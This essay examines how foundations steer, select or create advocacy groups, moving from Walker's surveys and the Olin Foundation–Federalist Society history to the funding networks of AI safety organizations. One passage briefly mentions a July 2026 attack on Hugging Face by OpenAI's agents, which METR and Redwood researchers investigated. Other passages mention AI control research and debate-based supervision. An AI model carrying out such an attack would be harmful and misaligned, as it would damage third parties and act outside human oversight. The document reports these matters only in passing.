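Stinchcombe's argument was about types of organization that arose in the same period, so applying it to a single advocacy group extends it. Later researchers have similarly extended it to business founders, whose early choices can shape a company for decades. If the argument also holds for advocacy groups, then when the money ends, groups that a funder steered should be more likely to return to their old tactics than groups it created are to change theirs. The difference may be small, though, because a protest group that hires permanent staff with its grant has also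 changed its form.

Some founded groups, including the Farm Bureau and SDS, have changed course, but both had members who could overrule the original plan. A founder's influence may last longest in groups without members, such as the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids.

The field that Elkind studied also changed course, though more slowly. From the 1950s on, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations helped establish international population work around family planning, which aimed to lower birth rates through contraception. In the 1990s, with help from both foundations, activists replaced that aim with a broader one of women's health and equality.

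### What Walker's figures leave open

Walker found that 46 percent of groups with government money wanted more government, compared with 21 percent of groups without it. His two questions, on social services and regulation, were about goals, so the comparison doesn't cover tactics.

Imagine 100 groups with government money and 100 without, with 46 and 21 of them wanting more government. At least three histories would lead there:

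- Under steering, 21 groups in each set wanted more government to begin with, and 25 of the funded groups changed their minds after they got grants.
- Under selection, 67 of the 200 had always wanted more, and agencies gave grants to 46 of these and to 54 others. Nobody changed their mind.
- Under creation, agencies funded 70 existing groups without regard to their views, about 15 of which wanted more government. They also started 30 new groups, all of which did. That makes 45, one short of the total.

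The survey results would be nearly the same in each case. Walker favored the explanation that agencies choose like-minded groups to sponsor, but what he wrote would also apply to agencies that start such groups.

His other figures are evidence that creation isn't the whole explanation. Only 30 percent of the groups that ever received government money had it at the start, which is why the example has only 30 new groups. Even if all of them wanted more government, which is unlikely, creation alone would fall just short of 46 percent. The correlation was highest among profit-sector groups, at .33, yet government had helped to start fewer than one in twenty of those. It was .21 among nonprofit-sector groups, where government start-up money was much more common. The difference between .33 and .21 could be chance, but creation can hardly explain the profit-sector figure. An agency might encourage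 people to form a group without paying for it, and these percentages wouldn't reflect that influence.

To separate steering from selection, researchers would need to ask the same groups more than once. Selection would be the better explanation if groups that first got government money after 1980 already wanted more government in 1980, and steering would be if they came to want it only after they were funded. Walker's 1985 survey could support this comparison if it repeated the two questions and enough of the same groups replied, although a group that began at an agency's suggestion would have no earlier answer to compare.

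## When funder and movement share staff and beliefs

Asking a group about its views before and after a grant can reveal a funder's influence only if the two disagreed at the start. Many funders and grantees already agree before the grant because they studied under the same professors, worked for the same employers or belong to the same movement. The grant then changes nobody's opinion, and the grant letter may set few conditions. The funder may have little influence over such a group, or it may have influenced the group earlier through these connections.

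### Why allies get fewer conditions

Theories of delegation describe a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. They often start from the ally principle, which *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines roughly as the idea that, other things being equal, a rational principal gives more authority to agents who share its preferences. Most of this work concerns legislatures, courts and government agencies, but a foundation is a principal too, and King (2026) applies similar models to donors and recipients in foreign aid.

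Suppose the foundation in the city with lead in its water wants its group to spend about 20 percent of its effort on outside tactics, a little more or less depending on events. It could write a detailed plan in January, but by June a councillor may have resigned or a child may have fallen ill, and the plan will differ from what the foundation would then prefer by, say, 15 percentage points on average. Or it could let the director decide. She can respond to events as they happen, but she may disagree with the foundation about what is best. If she wants to spend 8 points more on outside tactics than the foundation does, her choices will be closer to its preference than the plan would be, so it should let her decide. If she wants to spend 40 points more, it should insist on the plan.

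Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions models like this depend on. Surprisingly few results need a principal who dislikes risk, and neither does the water example, because it only compares average errors. Many more results depend on the uncertainty being the same whichever policy the agent chooses, which is often not true in practice. A foundation that can pay for something predictable, such as a printed guide to water filters, has less to gain from a director's judgment, even if it agrees with her about everything.

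Gersen and Vermeule argue that the ally principle fails in many real cases. For example, a foundation that wants the public to believe an evaluation of its grants should probably hire a skeptic, because praise from an ally is weak evidence. A model in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* suggests that when the agent is an organization, disagreement among its members can be enough to undermine the principle. A foundation might trust a group's director completely and still want conditions on a grant because it has doubts about the organizers she hired.

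A grant letter without conditions is poor evidence that a group is independent, because a funder that has found a director who agrees with it has little use for conditions.

### Trust, speed and long grants

American conservative philanthropy is the usual example of funders who trust their grantees. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy's *Moving a Public Policy Agenda* (1997) covers about 2,400 grants that 12 conservative foundations awarded from 1992 to 1994. The foundations gave $300 million, of which $210 million supported conservative policy goals. Almost half of the policy money that went to recipients outside universities came with no restrictions on its use. Many of the foundations had been funding similar work for as long as two decades.

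Both sides gain when funder and movement share staff and beliefs. With an unrestricted grant, a director can pay the rent and move her staff to a new bill the day someone introduces it. A long commitment lets her hire people who would not leave a secure job for a one-year project. The foundation officer, who already knows her, can approve a grant in a phone call. But a stranger with an equally good plan has to supply references and wait, so most of the benefit goes to people the funder already knows.

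Progressive funders still often give for shorter periods and with more restrictions, according to Inside Philanthropy. Many of their grants last one to three years and pay for a particular project. This complicates the ally principle, because liberal foundations also mostly fund groups that share their politics. In a foreword to the 1997 report, the historian of think tanks James A. Smith wrote that the difference arose because mainstream foundations liked to test specific projects and look for measurable results, and were less drawn to vaguer goals such as moving public opinion. So shared politics may make it possible for a foundation to give longer, less restricted grants without making it want to.

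The 1997 figures cannot show how often agreement leads to long grants in general, because the committee picked foundations already known for supporting conservative groups. It also presented those foundations as a lesson in effective giving, which gave it some reason to make them look effective.

### Grants as subsidies

Research on Congress suggests another reason to give money to people who already agree. Lobbyists mostly lobby their allies, but if they were buying votes or changing minds, one would expect them to concentrate on undecided legislators. The prices are also oddly low. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites one careful estimate that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, and notes that even its own readers could occasionally afford a vote at that price.

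Their explanation is that lobbying works mainly as a subsidy. Legislators care about several issues and lack the time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who shares one of their goals supplies research, draft amendments and head counts of likely votes, so the legislators do more on that issue. This help changes what a legislator can do without changing what she wants, though to an outsider she may appear to be working for the lobbyist.

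Hall and Deardorff distinguish a simple grant, which adds to a legislator's resources, from a matching grant, which grows with the effort she puts in. They think lobbying is usually more like a matching grant. Both have close counterparts in philanthropy. Suppose a neighborhood group has 100 staff hours a week, and its director spends 30 on lead pipes and 70 on tenants' rights. A foundation that cares only about pipes pays for another 50 hours, with no conditions. If the director keeps the same proportions, pipes get 15 of the new hours and tenants' rights get 35. If she had already been spending 90 of the 100 hours on pipes, they would get 45 of the new ones. A funder therefore gets the most from an unrestricted grant by giving it to its strongest allies, and Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to choose the same way.

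Suppose the foundation instead offers one hour of help for each hour the original director spends on pipes. She moves 10 hours from tenants to pipes, so pipes get 80 hours, 40 from her and 40 from the foundation, and tenants get 60. Her group has grown by 40 hours a week, but tenants get less help than before, even though she cares about them just as much.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig used this theory to describe corruption without bribery. In Matthew Yglesias's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators arrive in Washington passionate about several issues and soon depend on lobbyists' help. Because that help is available only for some issues, they spend more and more time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. Directors of advocacy groups might drift in the same way. If ten foundations care about water and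 none about tenants, a director who cares about both will probably end up working on water, and this shift would not show up in a survey of her opinions.

Hall and Deardorff wrote about Congress, so applying their theory to grants extends it. If a lobbyist retires, the congresswoman he helped still has her seat, salary and staff, but the director of an advocacy group might have no job, salary or staff without her funder. Calling a grant a "subsidy" implies that a smaller version of the work would go on without the money, which is plausible for an established group but doubtful for one that a patron founded.

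### A model of pressure and agreement

The subsidy account takes a group's preferences as given, but shared circles may have shaped them. A small model can include both effects. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and no study has estimated its terms. Let *x* be the percentage of its effort that a group spends on outside tactics, *g* the percentage the group wants and *f* the percentage the funder wants. The funder's leverage, *a*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control):

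x = (1 − a)g + af

If the group and funder share staff, friends and conferences, what the group wants may itself depend on what the funder wants. Let *h* be what the group would want on its own, and let *b*, also between 0 and 1, measure how far those shared circles have pulled it toward the funder:

g = (1 − b)h + bf

Suppose the group would want 60 percent on its own, the funder wants 20 percent, and leverage is 0.5. The table shows the results for different values of *b*.

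| Strength of shared circles (b) | What the group wants (g) | What it does (x) | Shift from g to x | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

With no shared circles, the grant moves the group from 60 to 40. The staff will notice a change that large and may complain about it. When *b* is 0.8, the grant moves the group only from 28 to 24, and the staff may well say that the funder leaves them alone. But the group ends up 36 points from where it would have been on its own, compared with 20 when there are no shared circles, so its dependence can grow even as the visible pressure shrinks.

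This does not depend on the numbers chosen. As *b* rises, the visible shift, a(1 − b)(h − f), gets smaller. The distance from *h*, [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)](h − f), gets larger if leverage is incomplete and the funder and the group would otherwise disagree.

The funder's incentives make the effect stronger. Without shared circles, if the funder gave up its leverage, the group would return from 40 to 60 and the funder would lose 20 points. When *b* is 0.8, it would lose only 4. If negotiating budgets and checking reports is as much of a burden to the funder as losing 5 points, it will keep its conditions in the first case and drop them in the second. The group will then do what it wants, but it will still be 32 points from *h*.

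The model's weak point is *h*, which nobody can observe, and which is hard even to define for a group that a foundation created.

The money also doesn't explain everything in *b*. A director might read a study, conclude that lobbying works better than picketing, and find that the foundation's staff had read it too. That is persuasion rather than channeling, since channeling means a shift that funding causes. The case is less clear if the foundation paid for the study, her fellowship and the conference where she heard about it. Its money then caused part of the change, though the study may still be right.

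### How views come to match

People who move between a funder and its grantees bring their outlook and friendships with them. James Piereson led the Olin Foundation from 1985 to 2005 and then the Simon Foundation, and the podcast Givers, Doers, & Thinkers describes him as a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank of the kind conservative foundations fund. His predecessor at Olin, Michael Joyce, went on to run the Bradley Foundation, another of the 12. AI safety funders and groups also exchange staff.

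Some funders go further and pay for a career from the beginning. A literature review by the Urban Institute describes how the Koch family's foundations gave students fellowships, and also endowed professorships and created think tanks that could employ them later. By the time a former fellow applies for a grant, she may have spent ten years among people the funder chose, so nobody has to tell her what the funder likes. But she probably applied for the fellowship because she already liked free markets, so the funder can't be responsible for all of her agreement.

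Shared boards are easier to document. Piereson sits on the board of *The New Criterion*, a conservative magazine of the arts. *Freedom and philanthropy*, the magazine's tribute to the Olin Foundation, says the magazine would not exist without the foundation's early interest and support. A board seat lets a funder's officer see the budget and vote on who runs the group. If Piereson joined only after the foundation had closed, his seat gave Olin no such control and is only a sign that he and the editors think alike.

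Friendship is harder to trace and may matter more. In The Texas Observer (1991), Piereson counted the neoconservative writers Irving Kristol, Midge Decter, Michael Novak and Norman Podhoretz among his friends. He said that a conservative critic named Gottfried had defined a neoconservative as anyone with a grant from the Olin Foundation. Piereson replied that neoconservatives received only a fraction of the money, and listed William F. Buckley Jr., Phyllis Schlafly, the Heritage Foundation and several universities among the other recipients. The list rebuts the complaint that Olin backed a single faction, but we can't tell from it whether applicants with friends at the foundation found it easier to get a grant than those without.

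A small circle of donors and grantees who agree with each other can also lose touch with the grassroots of their movement. In a passage that Hartmann quotes, the political scientists Robert Saldin and Steven Teles write that conservative intellectuals at magazines and think tanks deal with "a relatively small and self-selected group of wealthy conservative donors". The money protected these intellectuals from the wider conservative public and supported a separate culture, in which opposition to Donald Trump flourished. In 2016 they found that they could not stop him and were more isolated than anyone had realized.

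Finally, applicants guess what a funder wants and change their plans before applying. Suppose the water group's director wants to put 60 percent of her effort into outside tactics, but a friend at the foundation mentions that the board hates pickets. She writes 40 percent into her application, gets the grant and does what she promised. A researcher who takes the application as a record of what she wanted will see that it matches what she did and conclude that the funder had no effect. The friend may even have misread the board. Plans that applicants never submit leave even less evidence than plans that foundations reject.

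### Who influenced whom

The movement can also influence the funder. The people who run a foundation read the movement's books, hire its graduates and ask its leaders for advice. Suppose a funder would on its own want 20 percent outside tactics, but contact with the movement has brought it four fifths of the way to the movement's 60, so it now wants 52. With leverage of 0.5, its grant moves the group from 60 to 56. The group has moved 4 points, the same shift as before, while the funder has moved 32.

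The funder and the group may also have come together because they already held similar views. If the group had always wanted 28 percent and the funder 20, the group would want 28 and do 24, as in the table's third row. An outsider who knew both organizations' current views and everything the group did could not tell whether the funder had moved the group 36 points or 4.

Dates give some evidence of who influenced whom. If activists wrote in favor of lobbying for ten years before a foundation took an interest, they did not get the idea from the foundation. But one group can hold a view first without passing it on to the other, since the funder and the activists may both have learned it from the same professor.

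A funder that changes its mind provides a better test. Suppose the funder comes to favor 50 percent outside tactics. If shared circles shaped the group's views as strongly as in the third row, the group will in time come to want 52 percent. If the group had always wanted 28 percent, it will still want 28, although its grant may push it to do 39. Some grantees will refuse and look for money elsewhere, so researchers have to follow those that leave as well as those that stay. They also have to rule out an event, such as an election, that changed everyone's mind at once.

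A funder's disappearance provides limited evidence because the group goes from 24 to 28 in both cases. Its views would move toward 60 only if it had once held views near 60 and the shared circles also broke up, which could take years. A sudden loss does show whether the group can survive without the money, as when AI safety lost a major funder in 2022.

### The Olin Foundation and the Federalist Society

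The conservative legal movement is a useful test because the dates are known and researchers have read the files. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles used papers from both the Olin Foundation and the Federalist Society, an organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers. He found that foundations and organizers tried things, failed fairly often and learned from the failures, rather than following a grand strategy.

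The Olin Foundation held its political views well before the Society existed. According to the Urban Institute, John Olin became committed to conservative giving in the late 1960s, when student protests alarmed him. The Manhattan Institute's *A Gift of Freedom* (2006) says that in the 1970s he decided to devote his fortune to saving American enterprise. The foundation's president, William Simon, wanted a "counterintelligentsia" to offset the liberals who dominated universities and the press. So by 1982 the foundation was looking for people like the Society's founders.

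In the spring of that year, a small group of conservative law students held a conference on federalism at Yale. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birth of the Federalist Society* reports that the conference cost its backers $15,000. The money came from the Institute for Educational Affairs, which Olin and four other conservative foundations supported. The speakers included Robert Bork and the future Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. The conference went well, and several organizers decided to form a national group with student chapters. By the end of the summer, student leaders knew officers at Olin and other foundations personally.

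Olin and its allies adopted the Federalist Society rather than founding it. Their grant came before the national group, but the plan and the leaders came from the students. A *Politico* article quoted by Capital Research Center describes right-wing donors "who had been waiting for precisely this sort of organization", and says that with their help and some membership dues the budget passed $1 million. The donors acted quickly because the group was what they wanted, and they presumably would not have funded students who wanted to organize a tenants' union.

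How much the money mattered is harder to say. In National Review (2005), John J. Miller calls Olin's support for the conference a strong candidate for the most important grant the foundation ever made. Miller also wrote the foundation's authorized history, so he had some reason to see its grants as decisive. The students might have raised $15,000 elsewhere or held a smaller conference. After the conference, the Society depended more clearly on foundation money, because at first it had few practicing lawyers or wealthy alumni to ask. The Powerbase wiki page *Federalist Society for Law and Public Policy Studies* lists 122 grants from conservative foundations between 1985 and 2002, worth $8.9 million. A wiki is a weak source, but its total implies fairly modest support, about $73,000 a grant and roughly $500,000 a year.

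The foundations' way of giving fits the ally principle. Teles calls it "spread betting", according to Philanthropy Daily. The heads of the Olin, Bradley and Scaife foundations, who held their jobs for decades, made small grants to many organizers, expecting most to fail, and helped the organizers meet one another. By 1992 to 1994 the money had become concentrated, with 18 percent of the 12 foundations' grantees receiving over 75 percent of the dollars. One explanation is that, after making small grants to many newcomers, the foundations kept funding those that succeeded.

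There is little sign that funders changed the Society's tactics. The founders wanted to avoid factionalism, which meant keeping libertarians and traditional conservatives together. The Society told the ABA Journal that it does not lobby, litigate or take positions on controversial issues. Its members do all of this, often through other organizations such as the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, so a funder who wanted lawsuits had no need to press the Society to file them. It is also hard to believe that conservative law students in 1982 would have protested in the streets without funders' influence. In the model's terms, *h* was probably already close to *f*.

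Counting only the Society's own tactics would miss much of what it does. Hollis-Brusky (2015) notes that its executive office takes no credit for how members use their training, a practice Teles calls "boundary maintenance". But the founders and core members do not disclaim credit for what people in the Society's network do outside its events. When the ABA Journal wrote about the Society during the George W. Bush administration, 5 of the 11 lawyers in the White House counsel's office were members or had taken part in its events.

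There is also some support for the opposite view, that the movement led the funder. *A Gift of Freedom*, a review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, suggests that Miller's book can be read as a tribute to an industrialist or as an account of conservative intellectuals who allied themselves with a rich man to change American political culture. The career of Henry Manne, a law professor who wanted law schools to teach economics, fits the second reading. The Urban Institute reports that he tried to build a conservative law program at the University of Rochester in the late 1960s. The administration backed him, but he could not attract enough philanthropic money. In the early 1980s he tried at Emory University with Olin's support, but failed largely because the administration opposed it. He finally succeeded at George Mason University in Virginia. Manne pursued much the same aim without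 a major funder, with one, and with several, so he probably did not get it from any of them.

Olin's money did affect how far such ideas spread. From 1992 to 1994 the 12 foundations gave $16.5 million to law schools and to programs in law and economics, including $3.2 million to Harvard and $2 million to Yale. Unlike Manne, some students in those programs would have had no earlier view on the subject, so the funder may have contributed a good deal to what they later believed.

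According to the Open Society Foundations, the Olin Foundation spent down its assets, as John Olin had wished, and closed in 2005 after Piereson had led it for 20 years. The Federalist Society's influence kept growing. By the time of the Urban Institute's review, Chief Justice John Roberts and four of his colleagues on the Supreme Court had come through it, as had Scalia. The Society clearly did not need Olin by then, but everyone had known for some time that the closure was coming, other foundations with the same outlook were still giving, and the Society had thousands of lawyers to ask for dues. Teles told Hartmann that philanthropy often matters most when an organization is getting started, which fits this history. A change of mind at Olin while the Society still depended on its money would have been a more revealing test, but that never happened.

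## Who funds, founds and staffs AI safety groups

The Olin Foundation had settled its politics years before it met the founders of the Federalist Society. In AI safety, some of the activists came first, and Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the field's largest funder, was initially a skeptic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique explaining why he would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied publicly. Muehlhauser joined GiveWell in 2015, and in 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about both the risks of advanced AI and the effective altruism community.

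At this stage the movement probably influenced the funder more than the reverse. But Karnofsky may have changed his mind partly because AI improved a great deal between 2012 and 2016 and people with no tie to either side were becoming more worried about it.

### Two donors and a charity evaluator

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India reports that Tuna quit journalism in 2011 to work on the couple's giving and interviewed hundreds of experts over the following year. Many of them told her to fund causes she was passionate about. She decided instead to ask how many people a problem affects, how many others are working on it and whether philanthropy could make progress. These are also the usual tests in effective altruism.

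Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The funder and effective altruism took shape in the same few years, and some of the same people built both. Around 2015 the couple gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. In 2017 their foundation committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a name meant to attract other donors as well.

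Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has both founded and funded AI safety groups. He helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to such groups. He is a patron by Walker's definition and an entrepreneur by Nownes and Neeley's. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack post, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, and he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. The post's main criticism is that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, though it says three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly.

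Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a third large donor. He set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and it ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Groups that had planned around its grants had to look for money elsewhere, often from Open Philanthropy or Tallinn.

### A billion dollars in a year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people to work on AI safety) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion that year and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

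These figures are commitments, which groups will spend over several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The figures probably leave out much of Coefficient Giving's money for advocacy, because they have no category for AI governance and policy, which has a separate team there.

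The growth gives the largest funder more weight in its grantees' budgets. Epoch's new grant is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years, so the yearly sum has risen at least two and a half times. Coefficient Giving wanted this growth, and the head of the program writes with pride about its grantmakers encouraging grantees to submit bigger plans. A group that triples its staff on such a grant might find it hard to shrink back if the grant ended.

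Relatively few people make these funding decisions. In a May 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, about 10 to 33 people could commit $1 billion in a year. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

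Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the rush. Its staff think AI systems that transform society could arrive within a few years, and they want groups to be large enough to use the new philanthropic money they expect from AI wealth. They say they will still refuse many good proposals.

### "Part of our jobs"

Walker had to infer from the order in which laws and groups appeared that patrons took the initiative. Coefficient Giving says openly that when its staff think an organization should exist and doesn't, they consider it "part of our jobs" to help create it.

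Coefficient Giving described this method, which it called "active grantmaking", in a recruiting post in late 2025. The staff outline a project that would fill a gap, headhunt someone to run it, and persuade that person to take the money, reshaping the project around the founder's strengths and views. Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, wrote that they had done this several times with what he considered great success, but that it took much more staff time than reviewing applications. The gaps he listed included policy advocacy in neglected countries, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty.

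According to the May advertisement, Coefficient Giving makes grants in three ways. It funds proposals it receives, "often with some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator"; it renews past grantees' grants and expands the best performers; and it creates new grantees. These correspond fairly closely to steering, selection and creation. Its AI teams had shifted toward creation as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, and had closed a public request for proposals to free up staff for it.

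These posts show that Coefficient Giving founds groups, but they don't give a number. It has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and "multiple times" could mean a few groups or dozens. Staff who are recruiting for an active program also have reason to describe it as successful. Without a list of the groups that began this way, nobody can say what share of AI safety groups are patron-founded in the strict sense.

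### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start AI safety initiatives, with a list of ideas. It argues that every dangerous industry needs institutions to watch it, such as aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and that the main obstacle to building them for AI is a shortage of talented people.

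Besides advertising for founders, Coefficient Giving is employing talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals, approaching people directly and holding pitch days with other organizations. It particularly wants staff of the leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects.

Promising candidates submit proposals, and strong proposals lead to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay quickly. It automatically rejects proposals that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be written by AI. It pays the money in stages, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes.

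| Stage | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Developing the idea, building a team, testing the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launching an organization and expanding it |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | None given | Starting a large organization, or expanding one with a strong record |

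Pre-seed grants serve the same purpose as the $50,000 planning grant that the foundation gave its director in the city with lead in its water, but even the smallest is four times as large. Founders don't need a legal entity at this stage. Seed grants require either a legal entity or a charity that will sponsor the project. Founders can ask for more money as soon as the work is going well, even three months into the first grant.

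The funder defines the problem but gives founders considerable freedom in choosing a solution. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that they can pitch ideas not on its list, and that it expects the best founders to have strong opinions. It also advises them to talk to existing groups before they start, since some will conclude that they should join one instead. Both pieces of advice could make it less likely that the new groups all carry out the funder's own plan.

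Coefficient Giving's list of ideas and its scouts also make it hard to tell afterwards which groups it founded. One person might take an idea from the list after a scout calls her, while another applies with a project he has been planning for three years. Both get $5 million in seed money and incorporate in the same month. The patron founded her group and adopted his, but the grant records would look identical. Coefficient Giving could show the difference by publishing, with each grant, whether the idea came from its list and whether a scout found the founder.

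Scouts and referral bounties may bring in more founders from the circles the funder already draws on, because people tend to refer people they know. Direct approaches to company engineers could offset this. The call is Coefficient Giving's first of this kind, and its staff say they don't know how much interest it will attract.

### Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in July 2026, went to a new nonprofit called Resolution. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In its announcement, Resolution says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder.

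The four kinds of evidence from the history of the Farm Bureau and the tobacco center give a mixed answer about who started it.

Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Resolution was established in June, and Resolution announced the grant in the second week of July. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation, which puts that conversation no later than about the end of May. Unless the two sources mean different things by these dates, Irving was already talking to his future funder when the organization was set up.

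Resolution's plan and leadership appear to have come from Irving. He worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2018 he proposed, with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, that AI systems could debate each other in front of a human judge, so that the judge could assess arguments too difficult to check unaided. He had evidently been thinking about rigorous ways to supervise AI for years before he needed a grant. Resolution also published its case for automating alignment research when it launched, before it announced the grant.

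One patron is paying for everything, which points the other way, but share of the budget is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. On balance, Coefficient Giving probably adopted Irving's project when it started. The patron clearly determined the project's size, because without a funder that could commit $160 million in six weeks, Irving might have hired a handful of theorists and applied for more money later. The conditions on the last $52 million concern the organization's growth, not its conclusions, as one would expect from a patron that already agrees with its grantee.

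Resolution says it wants to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown results. Until then, its position is like the tobacco center's in its first years, except that the center had several smaller contributors.

### People who move, and people who are related

The best-documented family tie is between Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former leader, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. AFP reported the tie in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026). When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The grant also gave Karnofsky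 a seat on OpenAI's board. Four years later the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in it.

Disclosing the ties made them public but did not remove them. Showing whether they affected the grant would require comparing OpenAI with a rejected applicant that had a similar project, and few organizations closely resembled it in 2017.

Other people have moved between funders, groups, companies and governments:

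- Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, joined GiveWell and now directs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants.
- Caleb Watney, whom Coefficient Giving recently hired to lead its AI policy work in Washington, co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded.
- Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center, where METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
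- Ajeya Cotra worked at Coefficient Giving before she joined METR.

A few examples can't show how common such moves are. To find out, someone would have to count how many of all the staff at, say, fifty AI safety groups had worked for a funder, then do the same for another small field. The comparison matters because specialists in any new subject have few employers to choose from. When only a few dozen people knew much about AI risk, a funder that wanted informed grantmakers had to hire from among them.

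The funder and the movement also share recruiting channels. Coefficient Giving refers newcomers to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that it also funds. It recommends the 80,000 Hours job board for finding work in the field and at its own grantees. A newcomer could therefore take a course, get career advice and find a job entirely through one funder's grantees. This path is shorter than the Koch foundations' path from fellowship to think tank, but the principle is similar, and here too many people arrive because they already share the concern.

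There is some disagreement about how open the circle is. Under the May advertisement, a reader asked why Coefficient Giving could not hire more of the many bright people who wanted to be grantmakers. Muehlhauser answered that some senior posts needed years of experience, but his team had hired several people straight from university or graduate school. Another commenter replied that everyone he named had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Even if that is right, he named only four people, whom he had chosen as examples of success.

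The main scholarly study of this shared culture is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters enormously) and existential risk had merged into one community, where recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations.

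Their method is suited to studying how such a community works. It is less useful for deciding who influenced whom, because they did not follow the same people's views over time or compare those people with researchers who had come to worry about AI from outside the community. They give reasons to think that the circles in the earlier model of shared beliefs are strong, but they leave open the model's hard question of what the members would have thought otherwise.

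Hostile accounts go further, such as the Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by a conservative student newspaper. It argues that effective altruists planned the calls for a slowdown that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its evidence is mostly connections between people. It notes that one of the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack had worked at Coefficient Giving and another with 80,000 Hours, and it also lists marriages and former partners.

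Some of these connections are relevant, since Coefficient Giving pays for much of Redwood's work. Others are weak. The newspaper counts an account on a public effective altruism website as a tie, and it calls Jason Crawford, who is known for writing in favor of faster technological progress, a fellow effective altruist. People who already know each other can also react to the same event at the same time without planning to. Showing coordination would require messages or minutes, and the newspaper cites none. The short interval between a newspaper interview and a resignation thread shows that somebody prepared the announcement, as people who resign in public usually do.

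The movement's leaders dispute that it is a single bloc. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. He has a point about the past, although Coefficient Giving's billion dollars for AI in one year may be narrowing the gap.

### Money from AI companies

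Open Philanthropy's founders gave money to OpenAI, in which they have no stake, and invested in Anthropic. Their Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. They wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and hoped to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

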